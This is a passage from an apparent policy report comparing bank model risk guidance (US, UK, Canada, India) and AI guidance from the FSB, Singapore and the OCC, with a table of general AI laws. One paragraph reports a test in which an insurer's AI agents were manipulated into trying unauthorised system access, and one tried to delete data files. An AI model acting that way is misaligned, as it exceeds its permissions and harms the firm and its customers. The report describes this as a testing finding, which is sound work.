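A model may cause losses because it is wrong, or because staff use a sound model for a job it does not fit. The agencies' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find the flaws, have a reason to look for them and have the standing to get them fixed. Validators should generally not be the model's developers or users, or have a stake in its approval. Developers can do some of the validation, but someone independent has to review it. The agencies also pointed out that users seldom question a result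 that suits them. For example, a lending team that earns bonuses on volume has little reason to complain that a model approves too many loans.

A bank should also keep an inventory of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validations. This lets a bank see, for example, that ten of its models depend on the same forecast of house prices.

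### One credit score, from design to repair

Suppose that a bank builds a model for personal loans. It estimates the probability $p$ that an applicant will default within a year from income ($x_1$), existing debt ($x_2$) and missed payments ($x_3$):

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3$$

The bank refuses anyone with a probability above 10%. The developers write down what the model is for, which data they used and why they chose these three variables. The bank then enters the model in its inventory, with a note that nobody may use it for mortgages.

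Validation has three parts. The first, which starts before the bank uses the model, is an evaluation of conceptual soundness. The validators might notice that the developers used only past loans, so the data contain nothing about people the bank turned away. They also change the inputs a little and check that the estimates don't jump. If they find a serious flaw, the bank should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under tight limits, until someone fixes it. If nobody can, the bank should reject the model.

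The second part, ongoing monitoring, begins when the model goes live. Staff check that the data still arrive correctly, that new applicants resemble the old ones and that the scores roughly agree with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's. They also track overrides, where a loan officer approves somebody whose score is too low. If those loans usually do well, the model is scoring some good borrowers too low.

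Outcomes analysis, the third part, compares the estimates with what happened. Say the bank made 10,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 3%, so it expected 300 defaults, and it got 390. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 35, so the model looks too optimistic. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the validators have to judge whether the extra defaults came from a flaw in the model or from a bad year.

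The model may rank applicants correctly but give estimates that are too low. In that case the bank can recalibrate it by adding about 0.27 to $a$, which raises an estimate of 3% to 3.9%. An applicant who used to score 8% now scores 10.2% and doesn't get the loan. An independent reviewer checks the change, and the bank compares the old and new versions against the same outcomes.

If the bank had bought the score from a vendor, the same principles would apply, but it might not get to see the code. It would have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the score responds, and on comparing its results with those of other models. It would also need a plan in case the vendor stopped supplying the score.

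Banks following SR 11-7 had to test models, limit their use and sometimes stop using them, and the paperwork gave examiners something to check. These were substantive safety measures, but they were meant mainly to protect the bank. They hardly addressed the harm to an applicant who loses a loan because of a bad estimate.

### Whether validation caught bad models

The guidance led banks to spend heavily on regular validation, documentation and separate model risk teams, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). There is much less evidence on whether this kept banks from using bad models. Banks don't publish their validation reports, and examiners' findings are confidential, so the public doesn't learn about the bad models that validators catch, though it may read in the news about ones they miss.

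In January 2012, within about a year of the guidance, JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a London trading portfolio. According to the bank's report a year later, staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of the average its designer had intended. That error probably made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The reviewers had asked the unit to automate the process but approved the model before it had done so. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. Bad trades caused the loss, but the lower risk figure helped the traders stay within their limits.

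This is a single case from when the guidance was new, so it is weak evidence about the next fourteen years. But it shows that a bank can go through the steps, find a weakness and use the model anyway. Similarly, German supervisors approved banks' capital models, and the banks still understated their risks.

The industry's main complaint was about smaller banks. According to Orrick, feedback from banks and recent comments by the OCC indicated that SR 11-7 was working more like fixed requirements than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. The 2011 text allowed more flexibility. It called for a review of each model at least once a year, but that review could simply confirm earlier validation work, and a small bank with a few simple models could do much less than a large one. In 2025 the OCC still had to tell community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate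 models every year.

Examiners may have enforced the text too literally, or banks may have followed it literally to be safe, since validating every model once a year is easier to defend to an examiner than using judgement. Either way, the complaint is that effort was misdirected, and validation may still have caught many bad models at the largest banks.

### What London, Ottawa and Mumbai took

The Bank of England published its version, SS1/23, in May 2023 and applied it a year later to banks that have permission to use their own models for capital requirements. Its definition of a model repeats the American one almost word for word, except that the output no longer has to be quantitative, so a system that writes text or sorts complaints can count as a model. The Bank kept the inventory and independent validation, added a system for ranking models by materiality and complexity, and told each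 bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued a guideline for deposit-taking institutions in 2017. The new version, *Guideline E-23* (2025), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and also covers insurers, trust companies and foreign banks' branches. It keeps SR 11-7's division of a model into input, processing and output. But the output can be any "results", and the definition names AI and machine learning.

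A Canadian bank must rate the inherent risk of each model, taking into account how autonomous it is and how it affects customers. The rating determines how thoroughly the bank reviews the model and who must approve it. Only models with more than negligible risk go into the inventory. Anyone proposing an AI model should also consider how explainable it needs to be and whether it could produce biased results.

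A letter published with OSFI's *Guideline E-23* records how Canadian firms tried to soften the text. They wanted a narrower definition of a model, but OSFI kept it "intentionally broad". They asked to validate vendors' updates after installing them, and OSFI refused a general grace period, though firms can allow limited exceptions. When firms pointed out that some vendors won't hand over documentation, OSFI replied that firms were responsible for getting it. OSFI conceded mainly on timing. The draft had proposed 12 months to prepare, firms asked for three years, and they got almost 20 months.

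Firms also asked whether using ChatGPT to summarise documents would count as high risk. OSFI left the rating to each firm but said its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. By July 2026, firms had less than a year left to prepare (Friesen, 2026, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*).

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises the country's banks, began with a draft that covered only models for lending, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024). An RBI committee reported on AI in 2025, and in June 2026 a second draft extended the principles to all models. The RBI (2026) took comments until 24 July and issued the final guidance on 3 December.

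RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, has the same three components of a model as SR 11-7. Its definition also includes the phrase "theoretical, empirical, or judgement-based assumptions", which is not in SR 11-7 but is almost the same as one in Canada's E-23. The Indian drafters probably worked from both the American and Canadian texts, unless India and Canada each took the phrase from somewhere else.

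India's final guidance covers institutions ranging from foreign banks to rural cooperatives and credit information companies. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), firms should have a vendor's model independently validated even if the vendor has certified it. A board committee should approve every high-risk model. People must be able to override, suspend or deactivate an AI system, and firms should check whether staff rely on it too much. The RBI said further AI requirements may follow.

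The draft was more specific. It asked for "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, particularly for generative AI and models that deal with customers. It also said that customers should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to ask for a human, and that vendor contracts should give both the bank and its supervisor the right to audit the model. Chartis Research's *The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles* called the draft one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind from a banking regulator.

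Comprehensive rules are not always realistic for small firms. A rural cooperative bank has little chance of validating a frontier model independently or negotiating audit rights with its developer. The draft sensibly falls back on limiting the use of an AI model whose provider discloses too little. Without such a fallback, small firms would have a strong incentive to comply only on paper, as poorer countries did with parts of Basel II. The draft also told firms not to use any model that harms consumers. Taken literally, this would rule out every credit score, since they all sometimes lead lenders to refuse people who would have repaid.

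The copying was slow. SS1/23 came 12 years after SR 11-7, Canada's current E-23 came after 14 years, and the Indian guidance after 15, although Canada had an earlier guideline in 2017, six years after SR 11-7. The 2008 crisis could have led supervisors to write similar rules independently, but it cannot explain why they used the same words.

### The American withdrawal

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. A model now has to be a "complex" quantitative method, and mathematical theories alone no longer qualify. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no basis in statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank could argue that the three-variable credit score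 above is also too simple to count.

A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI. Other machine learning remains in scope, so the American agencies still expect a bank to validate a complex credit model that uses it. This table compares the five texts, with the Indian entries on models and generative AI taken from the June draft:

| Text | Output of a model | Generative AI | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
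| SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | Quantitative estimates | Not mentioned | Banks of all sizes |
| SS1/23 (UK, 2023) | Quantitative or qualitative | Covered if it fits the definition | Banks with approved capital models |
| E-23 (Canada, 2025) | Any results | Covered by the same principles | Banks, insurers and trust companies |
| RBI guidance (India, 2026) | Any results used in operations or decisions | Covered, with extra controls | Banks, finance companies and credit information companies |
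| SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | Quantitative estimates from complex methods | Excluded | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |

The size threshold is new. The 2011 text had none, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out. Orrick puts the old threshold at $1 billion, which is the figure the FDIC used when it adopted the guidance in 2017. Banks below the new threshold may still find the guidance relevant if they rely heavily on complicated models.

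The agencies kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation but cut most of the detail. They once said that banks should keep an inventory of their models, but now describe this as "common industry practice". They also base their judgment of validation on the quality of the review "rather than on organizational structure", so a bank has less reason to keep a separate validation team.

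The most quoted change is that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. The legal change is smaller than it sounds, because the OCC's 2021 rule on guidance already ruled out such criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 cites that rule and its counterparts at the other two agencies, and preserves the agencies' power to act when poor management of model risk amounts to an unsafe practice. The new sentence probably matters most to examiners, who can no longer treat the guidance as a checklist.

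The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) also presented the change as part of its work to reduce "unnecessary burden" and match supervision to risk. On generative and agentic AI, the agencies said only that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

A better argument for leaving generative AI out is that SR 11-7's methods assume a model produces a number that can later be compared with an outcome. A bank can see after a year whether a borrower defaulted, but no later event shows whether a chatbot's summary of a contract was right. The bank can have people grade a sample of the chatbot's answers, but it could not back-test them as SR 11-7 describes. American Banker's article, although critical, accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing their careful use.

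It objects that the agencies removed the old framework for such systems without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its AI agents, and the bank will have to guess what counts as a good answer. Agents can also pass work to one another, so one agent's error becomes the next one's input. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator, but with a chain of agents it is harder to say who is responsible for the result.

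The article also casts doubt on whether the label "guidance" means much. It reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. If so, banks were right to treat SR 11-7 as more than advice, and they may be slow to believe that the new text is optional.

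SR 26-2 mostly leaves generative AI alone, but it does tell banks to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls. This gives an examiner little to check. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to ask banks and others "in the near future" for information about the use of AI, including agents. Such a request gathers views but sets no standard. A separate AI framework for US bank examiners followed in November.

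### After the withdrawal

Britain, Canada and India had each turned the borrowed ideas into their own guidance, which the American agencies could not revoke. The RBI published its broader draft about two months after the Americans withdrew SR 11-7, and finished it in December. Canada has not loosened its text either. In October, *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported that OSFI was considering new minimum standards for banks because of frontier models and AI agents. The next day, *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported OSFI's view that firms need stronger governance, controls and testing as AI advances.

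Softer American rules on market risk capital, by contrast, led the European Commission to plan changes to keep a level playing field. Capital requirements make trading more expensive, and banks can move some trading to another country. Validating models costs less, and an Indian household cannot easily borrow in New York instead. Supervisors therefore face less competitive pressure to follow the Americans on model risk, at least for now. But less than eight months have passed, and supervisors rarely rewrite guidance that quickly.

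The four countries' rules had been converging on the main elements of SR 11-7, and they still share many of them, including independent review and the three parts of validation. But they have diverged on which systems count as models, which matters more for AI. From May 2027, an American bank with a branch in Toronto will have to assess the model risk of a chatbot it uses there, while SR 26-2 excludes the same chatbot at the bank's head office.

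## AI guidance issued by financial supervisors

Model risk guidance covers an AI system only if the system meets the supervisor's definition of a model. Since 2018, supervisors have also written guidance specifically about AI, first as ethical principles and later as advice on managing risk. Three of the most detailed texts, from Singapore, the FSB and the OCC, came out within four weeks in autumn 2026. They cover many of the same topics, but that alone doesn't show that one copied another.

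### From ethics to risk management

In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and the supervisor of its whole financial sector, published 14 voluntary principles on AI and data analytics. They are grouped under fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and are known as FEAT. One principle is that decisions made with AI should meet at least the same ethical standards as human decisions. Another is that firms should explain to customers, on request, which data was used in a decision about them and how the data affected it.

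The Dutch central bank followed in July 2019 with a discussion paper organised around the acronym SAFEST, for soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. The acronym includes all four of Singapore's words, but this does not by itself show copying, because the same words were in most writing about AI ethics at the time, including guidelines that an EU expert group had published in April.

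In Hong Kong, the HKMA took a different approach in its November 2019 circular. Most of the circular's twelve principles would be familiar to a bank examiner: an accountable board, enough expertise, explainable systems, good data, rigorous validation, an audit trail, control over vendors, monitoring, data protection, cyber security and a contingency plan. The remaining principle covers ethics, fairness and transparency together.

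Several more texts appeared in 2021. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published principles for using algorithms in decisions, South Korea's Financial Services Commission issued AI guidelines, and China's central bank issued a standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance. An expert group convened by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, proposed principles for insurers. IOSCO published six measures for brokers and asset managers that use AI, covering senior management, testing, staff skills, suppliers, disclosure and data. Japan's Financial Services Agency wrote principles on model risk rather than on AI.

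The Financial Stability Institute surveyed this first generation of texts in August 2021 and found the same themes almost everywhere, including reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. It also found that existing rules on governance and models already covered most of these themes. The texts mainly added a stronger emphasis on fairness and on human responsibility for what an AI system does.

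After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, supervisors turned to generative AI. In 2024 the HKMA told banks how to protect customers when using it, and ESMA, the EU's securities authority, explained how investor protection law applies to firms that use AI in services for retail investors. In December 2024 MAS published a review of banks' AI practices. The same month, Switzerland's FINMA issued guidance asking firms to keep an inventory of their AI applications, classify them by risk, test and document them, and have them independently reviewed. Fairness and ethics had been half of the headings in Singapore's 2018 guidance but were a minor topic in most of the new texts.

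A second survey by the Financial Stability Institute, also from December 2024, found that most financial authorities had not written separate AI rules because they thought existing ones covered most of the risks. It still recommended clearer guidance on governance, expertise, model risk, data and suppliers. Japan's supervisor published a discussion paper in March 2025, and in August EIOPA issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI.

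IOSCO's March 2025 consultation report mainly described how securities firms use AI and what could go wrong, including criminal misuse, weak models and data, dependence on a few suppliers, and staff who trust a system too much. In May 2026, IOSCO published an AI toolkit for supervisors, which the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade group for large banks, cites in a comment letter to the FSB (GFMA (2026)).

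### How many jurisdictions have guidance

There seems to be no complete register of AI guidance from financial supervisors, so we compiled our own count. The table below covers the FSB's 25 jurisdictions and gives the year in which a financial supervisor or an association of supervisors first issued a final text specifically about AI for the firms it oversees. It leaves out discussion papers, model risk guidance and letters that deal only with cyber attacks. The true count may be higher, since a circular in Turkish or Portuguese is easy to miss.

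| Year | New jurisdictions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Singapore | 1 |
| 2019 | Hong Kong | 2 |
| 2020 | None | 2 |
| 2021 | China, Germany, South Korea | 5 |
| 2022 | None | 5 |
| 2023 | Indonesia, United States | 7 |
| 2024 | Canada, EU, France, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland | 14 |
| 2025 | Russia | 15 |
| 2026 | Australia | 16 |

Some of these entries are thin. Indonesia's is a code of ethics for financial technology firms, and Russia's is a code of ethics for the whole financial market. The American entry is a model bulletin from the state insurance commissioners, Canada's is a notice from its securities regulators, and Australia's is the bank supervisor's letter of May 2026.

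On this count, AI guidance passed the halfway mark in 2024, six years after Singapore's principles. That is slightly faster than IOSCO's evidence-sharing agreement and the American model law on cyber security. As with Basel II, though, the speed depends largely on what counts as adoption. France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are in the table only because ESMA's statement on retail investors covers them. If that statement counts once, for the EU, the 2026 total is 12, just short of half. Adding discussion papers to the original count brings in Britain and Japan and raises the 2026 total to 18, but the halfway year is still 2024.

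Nine of the 16 jurisdictions first issued AI guidance in 2023 or 2024, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. Much of the guidance may therefore be a response to the same product. The count excludes notices that pass on another body's text, such as the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026), which announced the FSB's final report in Japanese.

### The FSB's twelve sound practices

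The FSB assessed AI's potential effects on financial stability in 2017 and again in 2024. In June 2026 it began to advise firms directly with a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) reports that FSB members worked on an "accelerated timeframe" to keep pace with advances in AI and planned to issue the final report later that year as a "US G20 deliverable".

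Firms and others had six weeks to comment. Respondents included banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain, American property insurers and South Africa's savings industry (FSB, 2026). The final version came out on 15 October, about 18 weeks after the draft, with more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026).

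Four of the twelve practices concern the whole firm, and eight concern individual uses of AI. Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to settle small claims. Under the four firm-wide practices, the board decides whether this fits the firm's strategy and risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to accept). The firm then decides who is responsible, adds AI to its existing risk management and makes sure its staff can keep up as the technology changes.

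Under the other eight, the firm rates how much harm the agent could do, chooses a suitable model and checks the data. If nobody can explain how the model reaches its decisions, the firm considers a simpler model or adds other controls. It tests the agent before and after launch, decides where a person has to be involved, and prepares for cyber attacks and for failures at the model's supplier.

DIGIT describes one of the report's case studies, in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The test found problems that a policy document would miss. But the FSB presents the practices as options, so a firm can choose an easier test.

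The practices are voluntary, and the FSB does not present them as an international standard. Smaller firms can adapt them or apply only the relevant ones. The FSB did not develop them for the risks of frontier models, although some would help with those risks, as Orrick (2026) notes. Boards are nonetheless "strongly encouraged" to consult them, and lawyers have begun to give similar advice. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) suggests that firms compare their governance with the FSB's framework and keep a central inventory of their AI, since the practices are likely to influence supervisors. If enough firms take that advice, examiners may come to regard the practices as normal even if no one formally adopts them.

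### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's new guidelines are the second generation of a policy that began with FEAT. They build on the 2024 review of major banks and on talks with firms, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS published a draft on 13 November 2025, and Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) reproduces the announcement. The draft has four parts:

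- oversight by the board and senior management;
- systems, policies and procedures for managing AI risk;
- controls over the life cycle of each AI system, from design to retirement;
- the skills and capacity a firm needs for its use of AI.

The guidelines complement the FEAT principles rather than replace them, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. Fairness therefore remains official policy in Singapore, though most of the new text is about risk management.

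While MAS was reviewing the comments, it published a practical toolkit. Its 24 partners, including banks, insurers and capital market firms, helped to write it, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Writing the toolkit with firms lets MAS learn early which controls work in practice. It also gives the largest firms an early say in what good practice looks like.

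MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, from a simple credit model to an AI agent. Firms should have the oversight and risk systems in place by October 2027 and the life cycle controls and skills by October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The full set of expectations will apply almost three years after the draft and ten years after FEAT.

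Like the FSB, MAS lets firms tailor their approach to their risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, found the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected its detailed controls to require major work from firms. Firms also remain accountable for AI that suppliers develop or run, as CNA reports in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

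### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for how its examiners should evaluate a bank's use of AI. The OCC now calls AI "Super Intelligence", citing an October executive order. The term covers the technology's future promise as well as everything that American law already called artificial intelligence, including ordinary fraud detection models.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI, which the US model risk guidance issued in April excludes, so it gives bankers some idea of what examiners will ask.

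For the insurer's claims agent above, the FSB's list starts with strategy, whereas an examiner using the OCC's framework starts with what the bank allows an AI system to do. The examiner then considers what would happen if the system failed or somebody misused it, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it. These matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may deserve stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

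Several of the framework's components cover limiting or containing an AI system. For example, examiners look at whether the bank can detect a failing agent, contain it and keep critical services running. The framework also includes a sample method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. However, the OCC describes the framework's controls as illustrative and leaves much to each examiner's judgement. It expects to update the document regularly.

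### How much the texts overlap

The FSB's and the OCC's lists are easy to compare because both consist of named items. The table below sorts the FSB's twelve practices and the OCC's sixteen components into common topics. We classified the items ourselves, mainly from their headings and short descriptions, and other readers would classify some of them differently.

| Topic | FSB practices | OCC components |
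|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Strategic direction and oversight; governance and accountability | Governance and accountability |
| Risk framework and records | AI risk management | Model risk management; documentation and auditability |
| Rating each use | Risk assessment | Risk classification and criticality |
| Data | Data governance | Data governance |
| Transparency | Explainability and transparency | Reporting and transparency |
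| Testing and monitoring | Performance management | Testing; performance monitoring |
| Human oversight | Human oversight | Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
| Cyber security | Cyber and ICT security | Cybersecurity |
| Suppliers | Third-party risk management | Third-party and vendor risk |
| Ability to adapt | Organisational adaptability | None |
| Choice of technology | Technology selection | None |
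| Permitted use | None | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Privacy | None | Privacy |
| Legal compliance | None | Compliance |
| Resilience | None | Operational resilience |
| Internal audit | None | Internal audit and independent challenge |

(A human "in the loop" typically approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in.)

The overlap is the number of shared topics divided by the number of distinct topics in the two lists together:

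$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{shared topics}}{\text{all distinct topics}} = \frac{9}{16} \approx 56\%$$

A few doubtful matches change the result substantially. The FSB's practice on transparency is about understanding how a system produces its results, whereas the OCC's component also concerns reporting. If these are different topics, the overlap falls to 8 out of 17, or 47%. The FSB also mentions business continuity in its practice on suppliers, which could count as resilience, and choosing a technology to fit a business need is close to defining its purpose. Accepting both matches raises the overlap to 11 out of 15, or 73%.

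The lists differ partly because the texts are for different readers. Only the FSB lists adaptability and technology selection, which are useful to a firm deciding whether and how to adopt AI. Most of the topics that only the OCC lists are routine in bank examinations. Neither list has a heading for fairness, although an examiner could raise unfair lending under compliance, and the FSB could address biased data under data governance.

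An overlap of 56% is hard to interpret without a benchmark. Hong Kong's twelve principles of 2019 are a useful one because they were written seven years before the FSB's text and so could not have been copied from it. Coded in the same way, they cover 11 topics. The FSB's list also has 11, and the two share 8 of the 14 distinct topics between them, an overlap of 57%. The FSB's list is therefore about as close to a 2019 circular from Hong Kong as it is to an American framework published three weeks after it. Supervisors had identified most of these topics before generative AI arrived, and the OCC could have reached a similar list without reading the FSB's.

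Comparing topics is also a crude way to measure agreement, because two supervisors can both cover testing while one wants an annual review and the other wants an outside team to attack the system.

### Evidence of copying

The evidence of influence is strongest between Singapore and the FSB. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the FSB's group on AI. She had presented Singapore's draft in November 2025, seven months before the FSB's draft. A footnote in the FSB's consultation report cites MAS's 2024 text as an example of how authorities stress governance, accountability and risk management. The same footnote lists texts from Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada, so the FSB was openly drawing on what national supervisors had already written.

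The two drafts are also structured alike, starting with the board, then covering risk management for the whole firm and then the controls for each AI system. Both link the strength of the controls to "materiality", a rating of how much a particular use of AI matters. The shared term is weaker evidence of influence than the shared structure, because the Bank of England had told banks to rank their models by materiality in 2023. But Singapore published first, the FSB cites its work, and the same official was involved in both drafts, so Singapore's work very likely shaped the FSB's.

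Influence may also have run from the FSB to MAS. MAS issued its final guidelines eight days before the FSB's, and noted at the time that other regulators and international bodies were also calling for AI risk management (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). MAS knew what the FSB was about to publish, so the timing cannot show which final text influenced the other.

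The link between the FSB and the OCC is much weaker. GFMA addressed its letter to Ho and to Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, who chairs the committee above Ho's group. Bowman's role put a senior American supervisor in charge of the process, but she does not work for the OCC, which has no seat of its own at the FSB. The framework opens by citing three American sources: a statute, an executive order and the OCC's own model risk bulletin.

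The OCC's staff could have read the FSB's draft in June, almost five months before they published their framework. But the items that distinguish the framework, such as independent challenge and compliance, come from American bank supervision. SR 11-7 already covered many of the topics the two documents share, so its influence on both explains the overlap at least as well as copying does.

Shared wording is usually the best evidence of copying, but it may be becoming less reliable. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a person then reviewed, edited and approved it. A language model trained on hundreds of supervisory documents will tend to produce their standard headings, even if its user has none of them in mind. Two agencies could then publish similar sentences without either having read the other's text. Nobody has shown that this happened here,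 but researchers who look for copied text in future guidance will have to allow for it.

Bowman's role may have affected the form of the FSB's text more than its topics. According to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026), she said in a July speech that she was working with regulators around the world to emphasise innovation in banking, including with AI, and she favoured a lighter touch for low-risk uses. The FSB's practices are voluntary and proportionate, and the consultation report warns that a firm which doesn't adopt AI may be worse at managing some risks, such as fraud. This fits both the American and Singaporean positions, and the FSB can rarely do more than recommend, so it would be wrong to credit Washington with the whole approach.

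### Where supervisors still differ

The texts differ most in whom they address and what happens next:

| | FSB | Singapore | OCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | 15 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Written for | Financial firms of all kinds | All financial firms in Singapore | Bank examiners |
| AI covered | All kinds | All kinds | Mainly generative and agentic AI |
| Structure | 12 practices | Four areas | 16 components in six pillars |
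| Dates for firms | None | October 2027 and October 2028 | None |

Singapore's guidelines are the only ones that come from a supervisor, address firms directly and include dates. The FSB has no power over any firm, so its practices matter only if firms or national supervisors adopt them. The OCC has power over banks, but it wrote its framework for its own staff, so banks will encounter it mainly through the questions examiners choose to ask.

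Other authorities use different forms of guidance, and the form affects who can be held to a text even where the topics are the same. EIOPA addressed its 2025 opinion to national insurance supervisors and based it on laws that already bind insurers. FINMA explained what it expects under existing Swiss rules. India covers AI in its model risk guidance, with extra controls for it.

Supervisors also disagree about how far to treat AI as a separate risk. Tan reports that Singapore expects boards to set a clear risk appetite as part of overseeing AI. The OCC tells examiners that AI is not a separate category of risk and that banks do not need a separate risk appetite for it. A bank could satisfy both by including AI in its general risk appetite, but in Singapore its board may have to discuss AI more explicitly.

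AI agents are the least settled topic. The OCC's framework already covers them in some detail, and the FSB added material on them between June and October. Singapore's guidelines also apply to agents, but MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need. Meanwhile, it is developing safeguards for agents with the industry (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). Other supervisors could copy those safeguards once they are finished, though by then many banks will have chosen their own controls.

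## General AI laws and how fast they have spread

A general AI law can protect people whom financial supervisors' guidance doesn't cover, such as job applicants rejected by an AI system. The European Union passed the most detailed one in 2024 but has since postponed a large part of it until the end of 2027.

### The laws so far

In this table, a law has binding duties if it obliges private firms to do something specific, whatever the penalty.

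| Jurisdiction | Proposed | Passed | Applies from | Binding duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 to August 2028, in stages | Yes | Partly in force, partly delayed |
| South Korea | May 2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 | Yes | In force |
| Japan | February 2025 | May 2025 | September 2025 | No | In force |
| Kazakhstan | 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | Yes | In force |
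| Vietnam | Autumn 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | Yes | In force |
| Taiwan | July 2024 | December 2025 | January 2026 | No | In force |
| Brazil | May 2023 | Senate only, December 2024 | None | Yes, if passed | Stalled in the lower house |
| Canada | June 2022 | Never | None | Yes, if passed | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Promised in July 2024 | Never | None | None | No government bill by early 2026 |

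Japan's law calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and contains no fines. Taiwan's mostly assigns tasks to the government. South Korea's has stricter requirements. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, have to manage its risks, arrange human oversight and explain its results. But the highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose any for at least the first year.

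The United States has no general federal AI law, though some states have their own. China has binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, but no single law for all of AI. Peru passed a short law to promote AI in July 2023, ten months before the EU adopted its own.

At least eight of the FSB's 25 jurisdictions, about a third, now have a general AI law: the EU, its five member states on the list, South Korea and Japan. More than five and a half years have passed since the EU proposed its law, whereas financial AI guidance reached half of the jurisdictions in six years. The difference would be much larger without the EU, whose single law accounts for six of the eight.

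### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and building face recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly need a label, and almost no rules apply to spam filters and most other systems.

Most of the law is about high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it serves a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, education, policing, migration or access to credit. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws, and Annex III lists the sensitive purposes.

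Before a company sells employers a system that ranks job applicants, for example, it has to look for risks and reduce them, check its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test the system's accuracy and security. It must then declare that the system complies, enter it in an EU database and monitor how it performs. The employer has to put trained people in charge and tell applicants about the system. A national authority can demand the documents and order the system off the market.

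These duties include substantial safety requirements, since the company has to test its system and an authority can stop it. Their weakness is that the company mostly assesses itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A company can also decide that its system is not high-risk because it only does a minor task, but it has to record its reasons and register the system. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems.

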